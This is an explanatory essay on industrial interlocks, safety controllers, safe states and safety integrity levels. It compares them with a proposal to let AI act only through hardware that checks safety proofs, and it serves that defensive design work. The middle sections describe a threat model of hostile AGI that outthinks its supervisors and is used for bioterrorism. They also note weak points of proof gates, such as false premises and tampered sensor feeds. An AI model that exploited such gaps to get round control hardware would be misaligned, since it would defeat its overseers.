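# Safety interlocks and certified safety controllers in industry, and what they imply for proof-gated AI

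## Interlocks, safety controllers and the proposal to gate AI actions on proofs

An interlock is a device, or a piece of control logic, that prevents a hazardous action unless defined conditions hold. The most familiar industrial example is a machine guard that stops the machine from running while the guard is open. Factories, chemical plants and railways have depended on interlocks for more than a century, and French railways were using captive keys to control track switches in the 1890s. Engineers have learned much about how interlocks fail, how to calculate their reliability and why workers disable them. Some researchers now want powerful AI systems to act on the physical world only through hardware that first checks a mathematical proof of safety, which would make that hardware an interlock. Whether industrial experience counts for or against this proposal depends on how closely such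 hardware resembles industrial interlocks.

### A press and its guard

A hydraulic press can crush a hand, so the builder puts the ram behind a movable guard. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of the German accident insurers, describes one such press component by component. Two position switches monitor the guard. Pressing one opens its contact, while pressing the other closes its contact, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both in the same way. Both switches feed a safety module, a small controller used only for safety. An ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC), the type of industrial computer that runs most automated machinery, handles the normal working cycle and commands three hydraulic valves. The PLC's commands have no effect without an enabling signal from the safety module.

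When somebody opens the guard, the module cuts the current to all three valves. Springs close the valves, oil can no longer leave the cylinder, and the ram stops. This is a safety function, meaning a specified action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Nearly every safety function consists of a sensor, some logic, and a final element that physically removes the power. On an electrically driven machine, the final element is usually a contactor, a heavy switch that a small current holds closed. In a guard circuit from the same handbook, the module releases two contactors, either of which can stop the motor. It accepts a new start command only if both have opened, so a contactor that has welded shut is detected at the next start.

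The logic is the most sophisticated part of the chain, but it contributes little to the risk of failure. For the press, Hauke and colleagues calculate about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the whole function. The valves account for more than four fifths of that figure and the safety module for about a tenth.

### Keys, switches, relays and controllers

Some interlocks contain no electronics. In a trapped-key system, a lock releases its key only when the equipment is in the right condition, and that key opens the next lock. *Locking devices*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a two-key version. Taking the first key out of the operator's panel isolates the machine. The worker puts this key into a second panel, which traps it and releases another key that opens the safety gate. The worker keeps the gate key while inside, and nobody can restart the machine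 until that key is back in the second panel and the first key is back in the operator's panel. Where several people enter, each can carry a key, and the machine stays off until every key has been returned.

The scheme depends on each key being unique, because a lock cannot detect that someone has a spare. STFC (2023), the British research council that runs large laboratories with lasers, radiation sources and high voltages, keeps a central register of key numbers because a duplicate could compromise a system.

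Guard switches do the same job electrically. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 14119, sorts them into five types by how the guard acts on the switch. In the simplest, a cam or hinge presses a plain mechanical switch. Others need a specially shaped metal tongue, and contactless types detect a nearby object or read a coded radio tag. Trapped keys are the fifth type. Some guards also lock and stay shut until the danger has passed, which matters for a heavy rotor that takes a minute to run down.

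A switch on a gate detects whether the gate is shut but does not detect whether the cell is empty, which is a serious limitation. *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures*, from the regulator HSE, ranks a simple interlocked gate on a perimeter fence below a key-exchange system. Opening the interlocked gate stops the machine, but someone can then close the gate by accident while a colleague is still inside, and the machine can start again. With a key-exchange system, the person inside keeps the key and so controls the restart.

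The logic in the middle of the chain also comes in several forms. The safety module in the press is usually called a safety relay, a compact unit for one or a few fixed functions. Larger installations use a safety PLC, a programmable controller built to detect its own faults and go to a defined safe state when it finds one. The handbook by Hauke and colleagues describes a paper-cutting guillotine whose controller monitors itself. The operator must press two buttons, one with each hand, at nearly the same time. Two microcontrollers read the buttons separately, and the knife moves only if both permit the cut. They also exchange data, check the relays and valves that drive the knife and clamp, and run self-tests in the background. If they disagree, the machine stops by the end of the cycle at the latest.

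The equivalent in refineries and chemical plants is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which consists of the sensors, logic and valves or switches that carry out safety functions separately from normal control. For instance, a temperature sensor may trigger a valve that shuts off the heating fluid before a vessel overheats. The hazard is a fire or a toxic release, which is more serious than an injury to one worker's hand, and the system has to finish acting before the process runs out of control.

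### Why safety logic stands apart

The press has a safety controller separate from its ordinary PLC because a safety function often has to act when normal control has gone wrong. The PLC could also read the guard switches, which would save the price of the safety module, but then a single fault could command the dangerous movement and disable the protection against it. Separation also means the safety logic can stay small enough for someone to examine all of it, while the control program grows and changes with production.

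The separation is mostly one-way, because the ordinary controller can also stop the machine but cannot override the safety module when the module withholds permission. The PLC on the press, for example, reads position sensors on the valves and blocks the next stroke if a valve has stuck. In one of the handbook's guard circuits, the ordinary PLC can release both contactors by itself. Process plants commonly separate the two systems further by giving the SIS its own sensors and valves, so that they share as little as possible.

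### The standards and the safety lifecycle

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. It grades them in four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 2010 edition is still the published one, though voting on a third edition closed in November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. Process plants follow IEC 61511, whose first part is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016). Machinery has two competing standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. IEC 62061, published as IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), belongs to the IEC 61508 family. ISO 13849 has long covered hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts as well as electrical ones, and ISO revised it thoroughly in 2023, as DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) describes. Hauke and colleagues report a survey from 2012 and 2013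 in which 90 per cent of 715 respondents used ISO 13849. IEC and ISO tried to merge the two standards but gave up in 2015. ISO 14119 covers the interlocks on guards and leaves the processing of their signals to the two machinery standards.

All of these standards treat the device as one stage in a longer process, the safety lifecycle, which starts with a risk assessment before any hardware exists. Designers decide which safety functions the equipment needs and how much risk each must remove, then build the functions, compare the reliability they achieved with the reliability they required, and go back if it falls short. Testing, operation, maintenance, modification and decommissioning follow. Under STFC's interlock code, even a minor modification means considering every step again, if only to confirm that nothing else has to change. A module can work perfectly and still protect nobody if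 it stops the wrong axis of a robot. As Hauke and colleagues stress, a protective control reduces risk only if somebody defined its safety function correctly at the outset.

### Provable contracts

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match and then surpass people across most kinds of mental work. They assume that some of these machines will be hostile, or will serve hostile people, and will outthink anyone who supervises them. Training a system to behave well or testing it for bad behaviour gives no guarantee against such an adversary. They argue that mathematics might provide one, because even a highly intelligent system cannot prove a false statement.

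The proposal centers on the "provable contract", which governs a physical action "by using secure hardware to provably check compliance with a formal specification" before the action happens. Equipment governed by such a contract is called "provably compliant hardware". An ordinary example is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. More ambitious examples are an aircraft that cannot fly into buildings and a graphics processor (GPU, the chip on which most AI runs) that will not execute a program without a proof of compliance.

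A bioterrorism scenario illustrates how the safeguards are meant to work together. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and disperses the virus with drones. Under the proposal, each machine is a separate barrier: the GPUs would not run an uncertified AI program, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The claim is that violations would be "provably physically impossible", so compliance would not depend on the threat of punishment.

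The programs would be proof-carrying code, the computer scientist George Necula's term from the late 1990s for software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy stated rules. Necula's original applications were modest, such as showing that a program never uses one type of data as if it were another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to the behavior of AI systems and the machines they operate. They also provide for "meta-contracts", rules about who may change the other rules and how, which correspond roughly to the management of change in an industrial lifecycle.

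Proof-gated actuation is the part of this programme that most resembles an interlock, because hardware carries out a command only after checking a mathematical proof that the command meets a safety specification. Provable contracts are a broader class that may instead check a cryptographic signature or some other credential. Other researchers have since proposed their own designs. In the press example, the AI would replace the ordinary PLC, and the proof checker would replace the safety module. The AI can be arbitrarily large and opaque, but its command reaches the motor or valve only if the checker approves it.

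### Why checking is easier than finding

The proposal relies on the checker being able to be less capable than the AI, which is possible because checking a proof is easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A checker tests each step against the rules, and the time this takes is proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python.

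Finding a proof is harder than checking one because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If a proof took 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search would face about a trillion candidates. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 choices each would cut that to about two million, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems that break problems into subgoals to do well at the search. The AI can use any search method, including one that nobody understands, because a wrong proof fails the check regardless of who or what wrote it. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification.

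The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot confirm that the specification rules out the harm people had in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want humans to keep writing the specifications, with AI assistance.

### Two meanings of "proof", and two sorts of condition

In safety engineering, a proof test is a periodic test of equipment meant to reveal hidden failures, not a mathematical proof. Hauke and colleagues describe a motor circuit with a backup circuit breaker that trips if the main contactor welds shut. Someone has to test the breaker by hand, perhaps during maintenance, at intervals no longer than a hundredth of its mean time to dangerous failure. That mean time is 274 years, so the tests can be at most about two and three-quarter years apart. Passing the test is good evidence that the breaker works today, and weaker evidence that it will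 work next year. A mathematical proof does not weaken with time in this way, but it cannot show whether a particular breaker has seized.

Interlocks and proof gates also check different things. An industrial interlock depends on measurements of the equipment, such as whether the guard is shut or the pressure is below the limit. It keeps measuring while the machine runs, so if the guard opens halfway through a stroke, the ram stops. A proof gate depends on a statement about a command or program, derived from a model. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for real-time checks, but they also suggest storing the result so that the hardware verifies each program only the first time it runs. This is sound as long as the program stays the same, but the conditions around it can change after the check.

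To keep a drone clear of a crowd, a gate might require a proof that the flight plan stays 50 metres from a marked area, given the drone's starting position, its remaining battery charge and a bound on the wind. The proof can be valid even if the stated position is wrong. Its premises about the drone and the weather have to come from instruments, so a proof gate for physical action also depends on measured conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among their open challenge problems. They note that an attacker might alter the feed from a single camera, and suggest comparing several sensors. The gate would also need a contactor or valve at its output, and technicians would have to proof-test that part and the checker's own circuitry for as long as the device remained in service.

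## Safe states: when stopping or refusing is safe

Every interlock puts or keeps equipment in a condition assumed to be harmless. Engineers call this the safe state, meaning that the hazard in question cannot cause harm. For the hydraulic press, the safe state is a ram at rest with all three valves closed. A state can be safe against one hazard but not another. The stopped press cannot crush a hand, but its pipes may still hold oil at a pressure that would injure a fitter who opens them.

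In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a Norwegian university text, Lundteigen (2026) derives the safe state of each protective device from the safe state of the equipment it protects. For example, if a vessel is safe when no heating fluid reaches it, the safe state of the shutdown valve on the heating line is closed.

### Removing the energy

Most protective devices reach their safe state by losing power, a principle known as de-energise-to-trip. The press works this way, since springs close its valves when the safety module cuts the current. A blown fuse, a broken wire or a power cut has the same effect, so the designers do not have to predict which will happen. *De-Energize to Trip systems*, from a Rockwell Automation manual, describes a safety controller that also goes to its safe state when it detects a fault, by setting all its outputs to zero.

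The principle protects against lost energy and lost signals, but equipment also fails in other ways. *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides by the safety consultants Foord and Howard, cites typical failure shares from a reliability handbook. About 90 per cent of relay failures leave the circuit open, which cuts the power, while the other 10 per cent are short circuits, which keep it on. But in 60 per cent of valve failures the valve leaks when shut, which a spring cannot fix if the valve seat is worn, and in another 20 per cent it sticks.

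A sensor can fail in a way that prevents a trip. If the trip acts on high pressure, for example, and a dead transmitter sends a low signal, the logic treats the fault as low pressure. One remedy is a transmitter that forces its output outside the valid range when it detects an internal fault. Foord and Howard describe another, a reverse-acting transmitter whose signal falls as pressure rises, so a lost signal looks like high pressure and trips the plant. This avoids extra electronics, but maintenance staff have to remember that the instrument reads backwards.

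### Safety functions that need energy

Fire suppression systems, by contrast, are usually energise-to-trip, meaning they need power to open the valve or start the pump. A deluge system that released its water whenever the power failed would ruin equipment at every power cut. Emerson, which makes safety controllers, therefore describes fire and gas systems as normally de-energised. A broken wire has no visible effect until a fire breaks out, unless something monitors the line.

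HSE notes that such active protection depends heavily on utilities, and counts electricity and compressed air as part of the safety system. Designers back these up with batteries, standby supplies or pressurised accumulators, which also need maintenance.

Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* explains that the hazard analysis determines which principle to use, because it establishes what action will make the process safe. Sometimes either principle can deliver that action. Foord and Howard show both options for injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that halts a reaction. One uses an electric pump, which needs power at the critical moment. The other uses compressed nitrogen behind a valve that springs open without power. They conclude that energise-to-trip can work but is more complex and easier to get wrong.

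Large installations combine the two. When detectors on an offshore platform confirm a gas leak, the safety systems close the shutdown valves and stop the main generators, because they could ignite the gas. They also start the fire pumps and an emergency generator.

### Refusing, stopping, locking and warning

An industrial centrifuge has a heavy drum that keeps turning long after the motor has stopped. It might have four kinds of protection:

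- A permissive withholds the start until the lid is shut.
- A trip stops the running machine if vibration exceeds a limit.
- Guard locking holds the lid shut until the drum is at rest.
- An alarm warns that a bearing is getting hot and leaves the response to the operator.

HSE uses "interlock" only for a permissive, as distinct from a trip. A permissive resets itself, so starting is possible again as soon as someone shuts the lid. The cause of a trip may still be present, so the trip should stay in place until a person resets it, unless the designers can justify an automatic reset.

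Alarms are the weakest of the four. HSE assumes that operators will typically fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care with training, instructions and alarm design might reduce that to one in a hundred. A serious upset can also set off more alarms than anyone can handle.

Refusing a start is nearly always safe, because the equipment is already at rest. Refusing a command to running equipment is riskier, because the previous command stays in force. For example, refusing a command to open a cooling valve creates a danger. The same applies to a gate that withholds commands until it has checked a proof.

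### How fast protection has to act

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a machine. A hand that breaks a beam triggers a stop, but nothing holds the hand back, so the machine has to stop before the hand arrives. The curtain must therefore stand far enough away. The traditional formula is

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K the speed of approach, T the total stopping time, and C an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. With K at 2,000 mm/s and T at 0.25 s, the first term is 500 mm. Every extra tenth of a second adds 200 mm, so a worn brake can make a correctly placed curtain unsafe.

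ISO published the current edition of the standard, ISO 13855, in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the formula is now

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

The first term is unchanged. DDS replaces C, and the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation reports that this single quantity covers reaching over, through and under the beams. Z allows for factors such as measurement error and fading brakes. T includes the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. Anyone who measures T has to use the highest of ten readings.

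Suppose the two supplements come to 80 mm in the example, which makes S 580 mm. When the result is above 500 mm, the standard lets the designer recalculate at walking speed, 1,600 mm/s, but the distance used must be at least 500 mm. This gives 400 + 80 = 480 mm, so the curtain goes at 500 mm. These speeds do not cover someone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine, and ISO limits the standard to people aged 14 and over. If the machine can move towards the person, the designer has to add the distance it travels before it stops.

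The same arithmetic explains guard locking. If a rotor takes a minute to run down, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 96 metres in that time. Placing the guard that far from the rotor is impractical, so it has to stay locked until the rotor stops.

Safety functions in process plants have a deadline, called the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the engineering equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Under IEC 61511, as Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains, designers must specify a response time for each safety function that is short enough to bring the process to a safe state within that period.

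The logic uses little of the time available. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, gives typical figures of about a second for logic solvers and half a second to two seconds per inch of diameter for shutdown valves, so a 12-inch valve needs 6 to 24 seconds. The protective sleeve around a temperature sensor typically adds 5 to 40 seconds, according to the same issue.

These times also grow as equipment ages. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) examines the rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. The margin allows for fouled sensors and sticking valves. If response time grew by 10 per cent a year, compounded, it would be 2.7 times as long after ten years. A function that initially took half the available time would then exceed the available time by about a third. Dearden regards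 growth that fast as a sign of poor design, and suggests allowing 2 per cent a year for valves and sensors in clean service.

A gate therefore has to detect, decide and act faster than the hazard develops, even at the end of its service life. A permissive can take longer when waiting is harmless. For example, a request to start a cold machine can wait an hour for approval, but an hour is too long to delay a correction to an overheating reactor.

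### When stopping is itself dangerous

If a reactor running an exothermic reaction loses cooling, closing the feed valves keeps new material out, but the material already inside continues to produce heat and reacts faster as it gets hotter. Reaching a safe state may require emergency cooling, an inhibitor, or a valve that dumps the contents into another tank. Lundteigen notes that for some processes it is safer to keep operating until the reaction is complete.

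The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes a distillation column that was shut down but not safe. In October 2002, the column, at First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi, had been out of use for five weeks, and staff believed it was isolated. It still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene. Steam leaking through manual valves heated the chemical until it decomposed and the column exploded, injuring three workers. The CSB recommends that operators keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby.

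Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor's safe state includes keeping the cooling pumps running. A ventilator that breathes for a patient has no safe "off" state, so designers give it a battery and loud alarms, and hospital staff keep a hand-operated bag within reach.

In Lundteigen's list, the safe state for an aircraft is to continue flying to the nearest defined airport. This requires a fail-operational design, one that keeps performing its function after a fault. Airliners with computer-operated control surfaces carry several flight-control computers, so that others can take over when one fails. They also have degraded modes. On Airbus airliners, losing certain sensors or computers removes some automatic protections, including limits that help prevent a stall, and the pilot flies with less assistance. Similarly, a ship may continue to port on reduced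 engine power.

Designing a system to keep running after a fault (fail-operational design) is harder than designing it to stop. The two microcontrollers in the paper-cutting guillotine need only detect that they disagree, because the machine can then stop. If it had to keep running, the system would also have to determine which of them was wrong. One common solution is a backup controller that takes over when self-tests find a fault in the main one. The backup can be simpler, since it only needs to hold the equipment steady or bring it to rest. Lundteigen describes a version with two processors, only one of which issues commands at a time, and classes it as improving uptime rather than safety, although the two goals are hard to separate in an aircraft.

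Sometimes no single state is safe in all circumstances. An airbag has to inflate in a crash, but if it inflates on an open road, the driver may lose control. Lundteigen advises choosing the state that is safe in the most critical operating mode, which means accepting some danger in the others.

### Spurious trips and the hazards of restarting

A spurious trip is the activation of a safety function when there is no demand for it, such as an airbag inflating without a crash. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* lists causes including failed components, lost utilities, and sunlight that sets off a fire detector. De-energise-to-trip makes spurious trips more frequent because every power failure causes a shutdown. Backup devices can also make them more frequent. With two shutdown valves in series, either one can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also close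 by mistake, which roughly doubles the rate of false closures. Designers can reduce spurious trips by requiring several sensors to agree before a shutdown.

IEC 61508 classes failures that cause a spurious trip as "safe failures". *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) argues that this label is part of the reason engineers neglect them, even though IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Spurious trips interrupt production and create more chances for human error during the restart. They also lead operators to lose trust in the system and bypass it.

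Good data on the cost of spurious trips are scarce. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives companies an example scale of up to €50 million per trip, but the figure is only illustrative. Nuclear power gives some idea of the downtime. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 rapid shutdowns at American reactors since 2011, of which 464 were automatic. Over the past five years, units took about 11 days on average to return to full power. The tally includes both justified and spurious shutdowns.

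Restarting is also physically dangerous. CSB cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, though the estimate is based on a 1992 survey that covered only large property losses. A 2010 study of refineries attributed half of all incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. One reason, according to CSB (2017), is that many activities happen at once during startup and operators run many normally automatic systems by hand.

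*Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes accidents that happened during restarts. At the Phillips 66 refinery in Wood River in 2019, operators opened the wrong valve while restarting a unit after planned maintenance. About 50,000 pounds of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire, injuring one contractor. At DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, a solid plug formed in a pipe after a shutdown. Workers spent several days finding and dissolving it, and the toxic liquid behind it then escaped through open valves and drains into a building, where four employees died. The alert covers startups of every kind, so it shows that restarting is hazardous but not how much of the hazard comes from false trips.

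Designers can sometimes avoid an unnecessary shutdown by delaying the trip, if the process can tolerate the delay. PTQ describes a British refinery where a trip shuts off steam if it becomes too hot for the older pipes downstream. Losing the steam could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere on the site. The engineers simulated the process and chose a lower trip temperature and a time delay. The delay gives the control system a chance to recover from a mild upset, and PTQ reports that the trip still protects the pipes if the system doesn't recover.

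## Safety integrity levels and what protection has achieved

Anyone who specifies a safety function must decide how often it may fail. IEC 61508 expresses this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. It covers only dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act, so spurious trips are excluded.

The standard has two scales. When demands are rare, it uses PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. When they are frequent or continuous, it uses PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) reproduces both sets of bands. The last column adds the nearest performance levels from the machinery standard ISO 13849.

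| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | PFH, per hour (high or continuous demand) | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

Performance levels use only the hourly scale, because people open machine guards often. Level a, the weakest, lies below SIL 1, and levels b and c divide the SIL 1 band at 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The hydraulic press described earlier, at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, falls in the band for SIL 3 and level e.

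### Why rare and frequent demands need different measures

A shutdown valve may wait decades for its first real demand. Brissaud, Fernando and Declerck (2015), in *Sécurité fonctionnelle*, give a usual range of one demand in 10 years to one in 1,000 years. A valve that seizes during that time causes an accident only if a demand arrives before somebody finds the fault. Brissaud and colleagues therefore calculate the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) as the share of time the function is out of action. Multiplying PFDavg by the demand rate gives the accident rate.

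Multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. For example, a guard switch might fail dangerously once in 100 years on average and be tested every year. If only the tests revealed failures, each would stay hidden for about six months on average, so the switch would be out of action 0.5 per cent of the time and its PFDavg would be 0.005. If workers open the guard 100 times a year, multiplying gives one accident every two years. But the switch fails only once a century on average, and the next opening of the guard reveals the failure, so the true figure is about one accident in 100 years. At this demand rate, nearly every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event before the next test, so the failure rate itself is the right measure.

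IEC 61508 separates low-demand from high-demand operation at one demand a year. At that rate, a PFDavg of 10⁻⁴ means an average of one failure to act in 10,000 years. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so this is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. These two values are the upper limits of the SIL 4 band on the low-demand and high-demand scales.

### Dividing the risk between layers

The required SIL depends on how much risk remains after other protections are taken into account. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling 0.1 times a year. An operator who hears an alarm can prevent an explosion but fails one time in ten, the figure HSE assumes for a well-designed alarm. The company will tolerate at most 10⁻⁵ explosions a year.

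Without a safety function, the explosion frequency would be

0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻² a year.

The safety function therefore has to reduce it by a factor of 1,000:

PFDavg ≤ 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻² = 10⁻³.

This result falls exactly on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the designer specified only "SIL 2", a system with a PFDavg close to 10⁻², nearly ten times too high, would meet the requirement. The designer should therefore state the number as well or ask for SIL 3.

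The calculation also assumes that the alarm and the safety function fail independently. If both read the same temperature sensor, one failed sensor can disable both. In the worst case, the alarm fails whenever the safety function does, and the explosion frequency is 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the tolerable value.

Machine builders seldom have event frequencies to multiply. An annex to IEC 62061 offers them a scoring method instead. The builder scores how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is and whether someone could avoid the harm. The method grew out of research that HSE, the British regulator, funded and published as *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*.

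### What a SIL covers

A SIL applies to a whole safety function in a particular application. Suppose the sensor in a shutdown function has a PFDavg of 0.002, the logic 0.0001 and the valve 0.009. The total is about 0.011, in the SIL 1 band, although the logic alone would be good enough for SIL 3. The same valve might have a lower PFDavg in clean gas or with more frequent tests.

The number is only one of three parts:

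- Random hardware failure covers components that wear out or break. Engineers calculate PFDavg or PFH from failure rates, test intervals and repair times.
- Architectural constraints limit the SIL a design can claim according to how many hardware faults it can survive. Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, a SIL 3 function normally has to survive one fault, even if the calculation for a single channel gives a PFDavg better than 10⁻³. This protects against optimistic failure data.
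- Systematic capability concerns the care taken to avoid errors in specification, design and software. The standard prescribes more rigorous methods at higher levels.

The weakest of the three determines the highest SIL that can be claimed for the function. Only random hardware failure is calculated, so a function with a very low PFDavg can still fall short on either of the other two.

### Criticisms and replies

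The failure rates in the table are least convincing for software, which does not wear out, so all its faults are design errors. Redmill argues that testing cannot confirm these rates for a complex programmable system in a practical amount of time. A developer can show that the project followed the prescribed process, but not that the product achieved the rate.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, goes further and finds no technical basis for linking the recommended software techniques to any failure rate. He tests the link on a real system of 200,000 lines, developed by a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimates that one or two dangerous faults remained. He uses a theorem that gives a worst-case failure rate:

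λ ≤ N / (e × T)

where N is the number of remaining faults, T the hours of testing under realistic conditions and e about 2.718, provided that developers fix each fault when it first causes a failure. With T at 1,060 hours, the bound allows a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the bound may be pessimistic, but that is far too short a run to demonstrate SIL 1.

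Bishop considers the stricter methods partly justified, because moving up one level requires about ten times fewer dangerous faults. He proposes setting software targets as an expected number of dangerous faults, which would also account for program size. The same process applied to 10,000 lines might leave 0.05 dangerous faults on average, enough for SIL 1 under his model. His large system was acceptable in service because other safeguards limited the effect of its failures.

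The arithmetic is more reliable for hardware. Brissaud and colleagues calculated PFDavg for the same test cases in four ways, including fault trees and a set of approximate equations, and got similar results. But all four used the same failure rates and test assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that those inputs were right. The best defence against the charge of false precision is that each band spans a factor of ten, so assigning a system to one implies little precision.

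Even a sound calculation can understate the risk if the assumed demand rate is too low. If the reactor loses cooling once a year instead of once in ten years, explosions become ten times as frequent while the PFDavg stays the same. Redmill points out that confirming a rate of one demand a year means showing that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in 10,000 hours, which is at the limit of practical testing. Confirming the rate is easier where many identical systems are in use and their records can be pooled. IEC 61511 requires operators to compare actual demands with the assumed rate, though for rare events the comparison can take decades.

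Suppliers also use SILs as marks of quality. Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump", because a pump has no SIL apart from the function it serves. A SIL also does not show whether the designers chose the right property to make reliable. He cites an air traffic control system for which fast recovery mattered as much to the controllers as infrequent failure. It crashed during a test after a momentary loss of power. During the hour or so it took to restart, the controllers had only an old radio link to the pilots.

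British law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which they can judge only once they know the design options and costs. The SIL is set earlier, from a tolerable risk chosen at the specification stage. A function can therefore meet its SIL while the employer falls short of the legal duty by leaving out a cheap improvement.

Redmill still recommends keeping SILs. They give designers a target, connect that target to a level of rigour and serve as shorthand, although engineers could do this with the failure rates alone. He says anyone who claims a SIL for a component should supply evidence of how it was developed, assessed, tested and used.

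### Power presses in Britain

Accident records give at least partial evidence of whether protection reduces injuries, which SILs cannot provide because they are targets. British factory law already required guards on dangerous machinery when the Power Presses Regulations of 1965 added regular examinations of mechanical presses and their safety devices. The accident counts come from ministers' written answers in Parliament's official record, Hansard (1985) and Hansard (1986). Accidents at the tools of these presses rose from 235 in 1956 to 498 in 1964, then fell to 230 by 1967, 145 by 1974 and 27 by 1983. In Hansard (1984), a minister linked the reduction to the Regulations' six-monthly examinations.

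The fall of almost half between 1965 and 1967 fits that explanation, because it came quickly. But it followed an unusually bad year, and it only brought accidents back to their 1956 level. The later decline is harder to credit to the Regulations, because accidents also fell at machines they did not cover:

| Accidents at the tools | 1969 | 1974 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical presses and press brakes (regulated) | 245 | 145 | 27 |
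| Hydraulic and pneumatic press brakes (not regulated) | 29 | 15 | 3 |
| Metalworking hydraulic presses (not regulated) | no figure | 51 | 13 |

From 1974 to 1983, accidents fell by 81 per cent at the regulated machines and by 75 per cent at the unregulated hydraulic presses. Much of the decline must have a cause common to both, such as the contraction of British manufacturing or the general safety law passed in 1974. The hydraulic presses may also have benefited from guarding practices that spread from the regulated machines.

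The figures are counts rather than rates, and nobody recorded how many presses were in use or for how many hours. A shift between machine types could also distort them. In the United States, OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has noted a move towards hydraulic presses, which its mechanical press standard does not cover. According to Hansard's *Mechanical Presses*, the British counts came from annual surveys until 1974 and occasional ones afterwards, and did not record severity. They are evidence that inspecting guards had an early benefit, but they do not establish how large it was.

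### Trains that pass red signals

The railway evidence is stronger because it separates accidents by cause. In 2002 and 2003, Britain installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast or runs past one. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019. It classes 32 of them, all before 2002, as preventable by full automatic train protection, which supervises speed continuously.

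Four of these preventable accidents occurred between 1992 and 2001. At the same rate per train-kilometre, the traffic of 2002 to 2019 would have produced almost nine more. That comparison overstates the effect of TPWS, because railways were becoming safer anyway. Fatal accidents that no train protection could have prevented fell from 7.1 per billion train-kilometres in 1967–71 to 0.4 in 1997–2001, before TPWS existed. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports a long-term decline in all fatal train accidents of 5.5 per cent a year up to 2003. If the preventable accidents had continued to decline at that pace, about four would have been expected after 2001, but none occurred.

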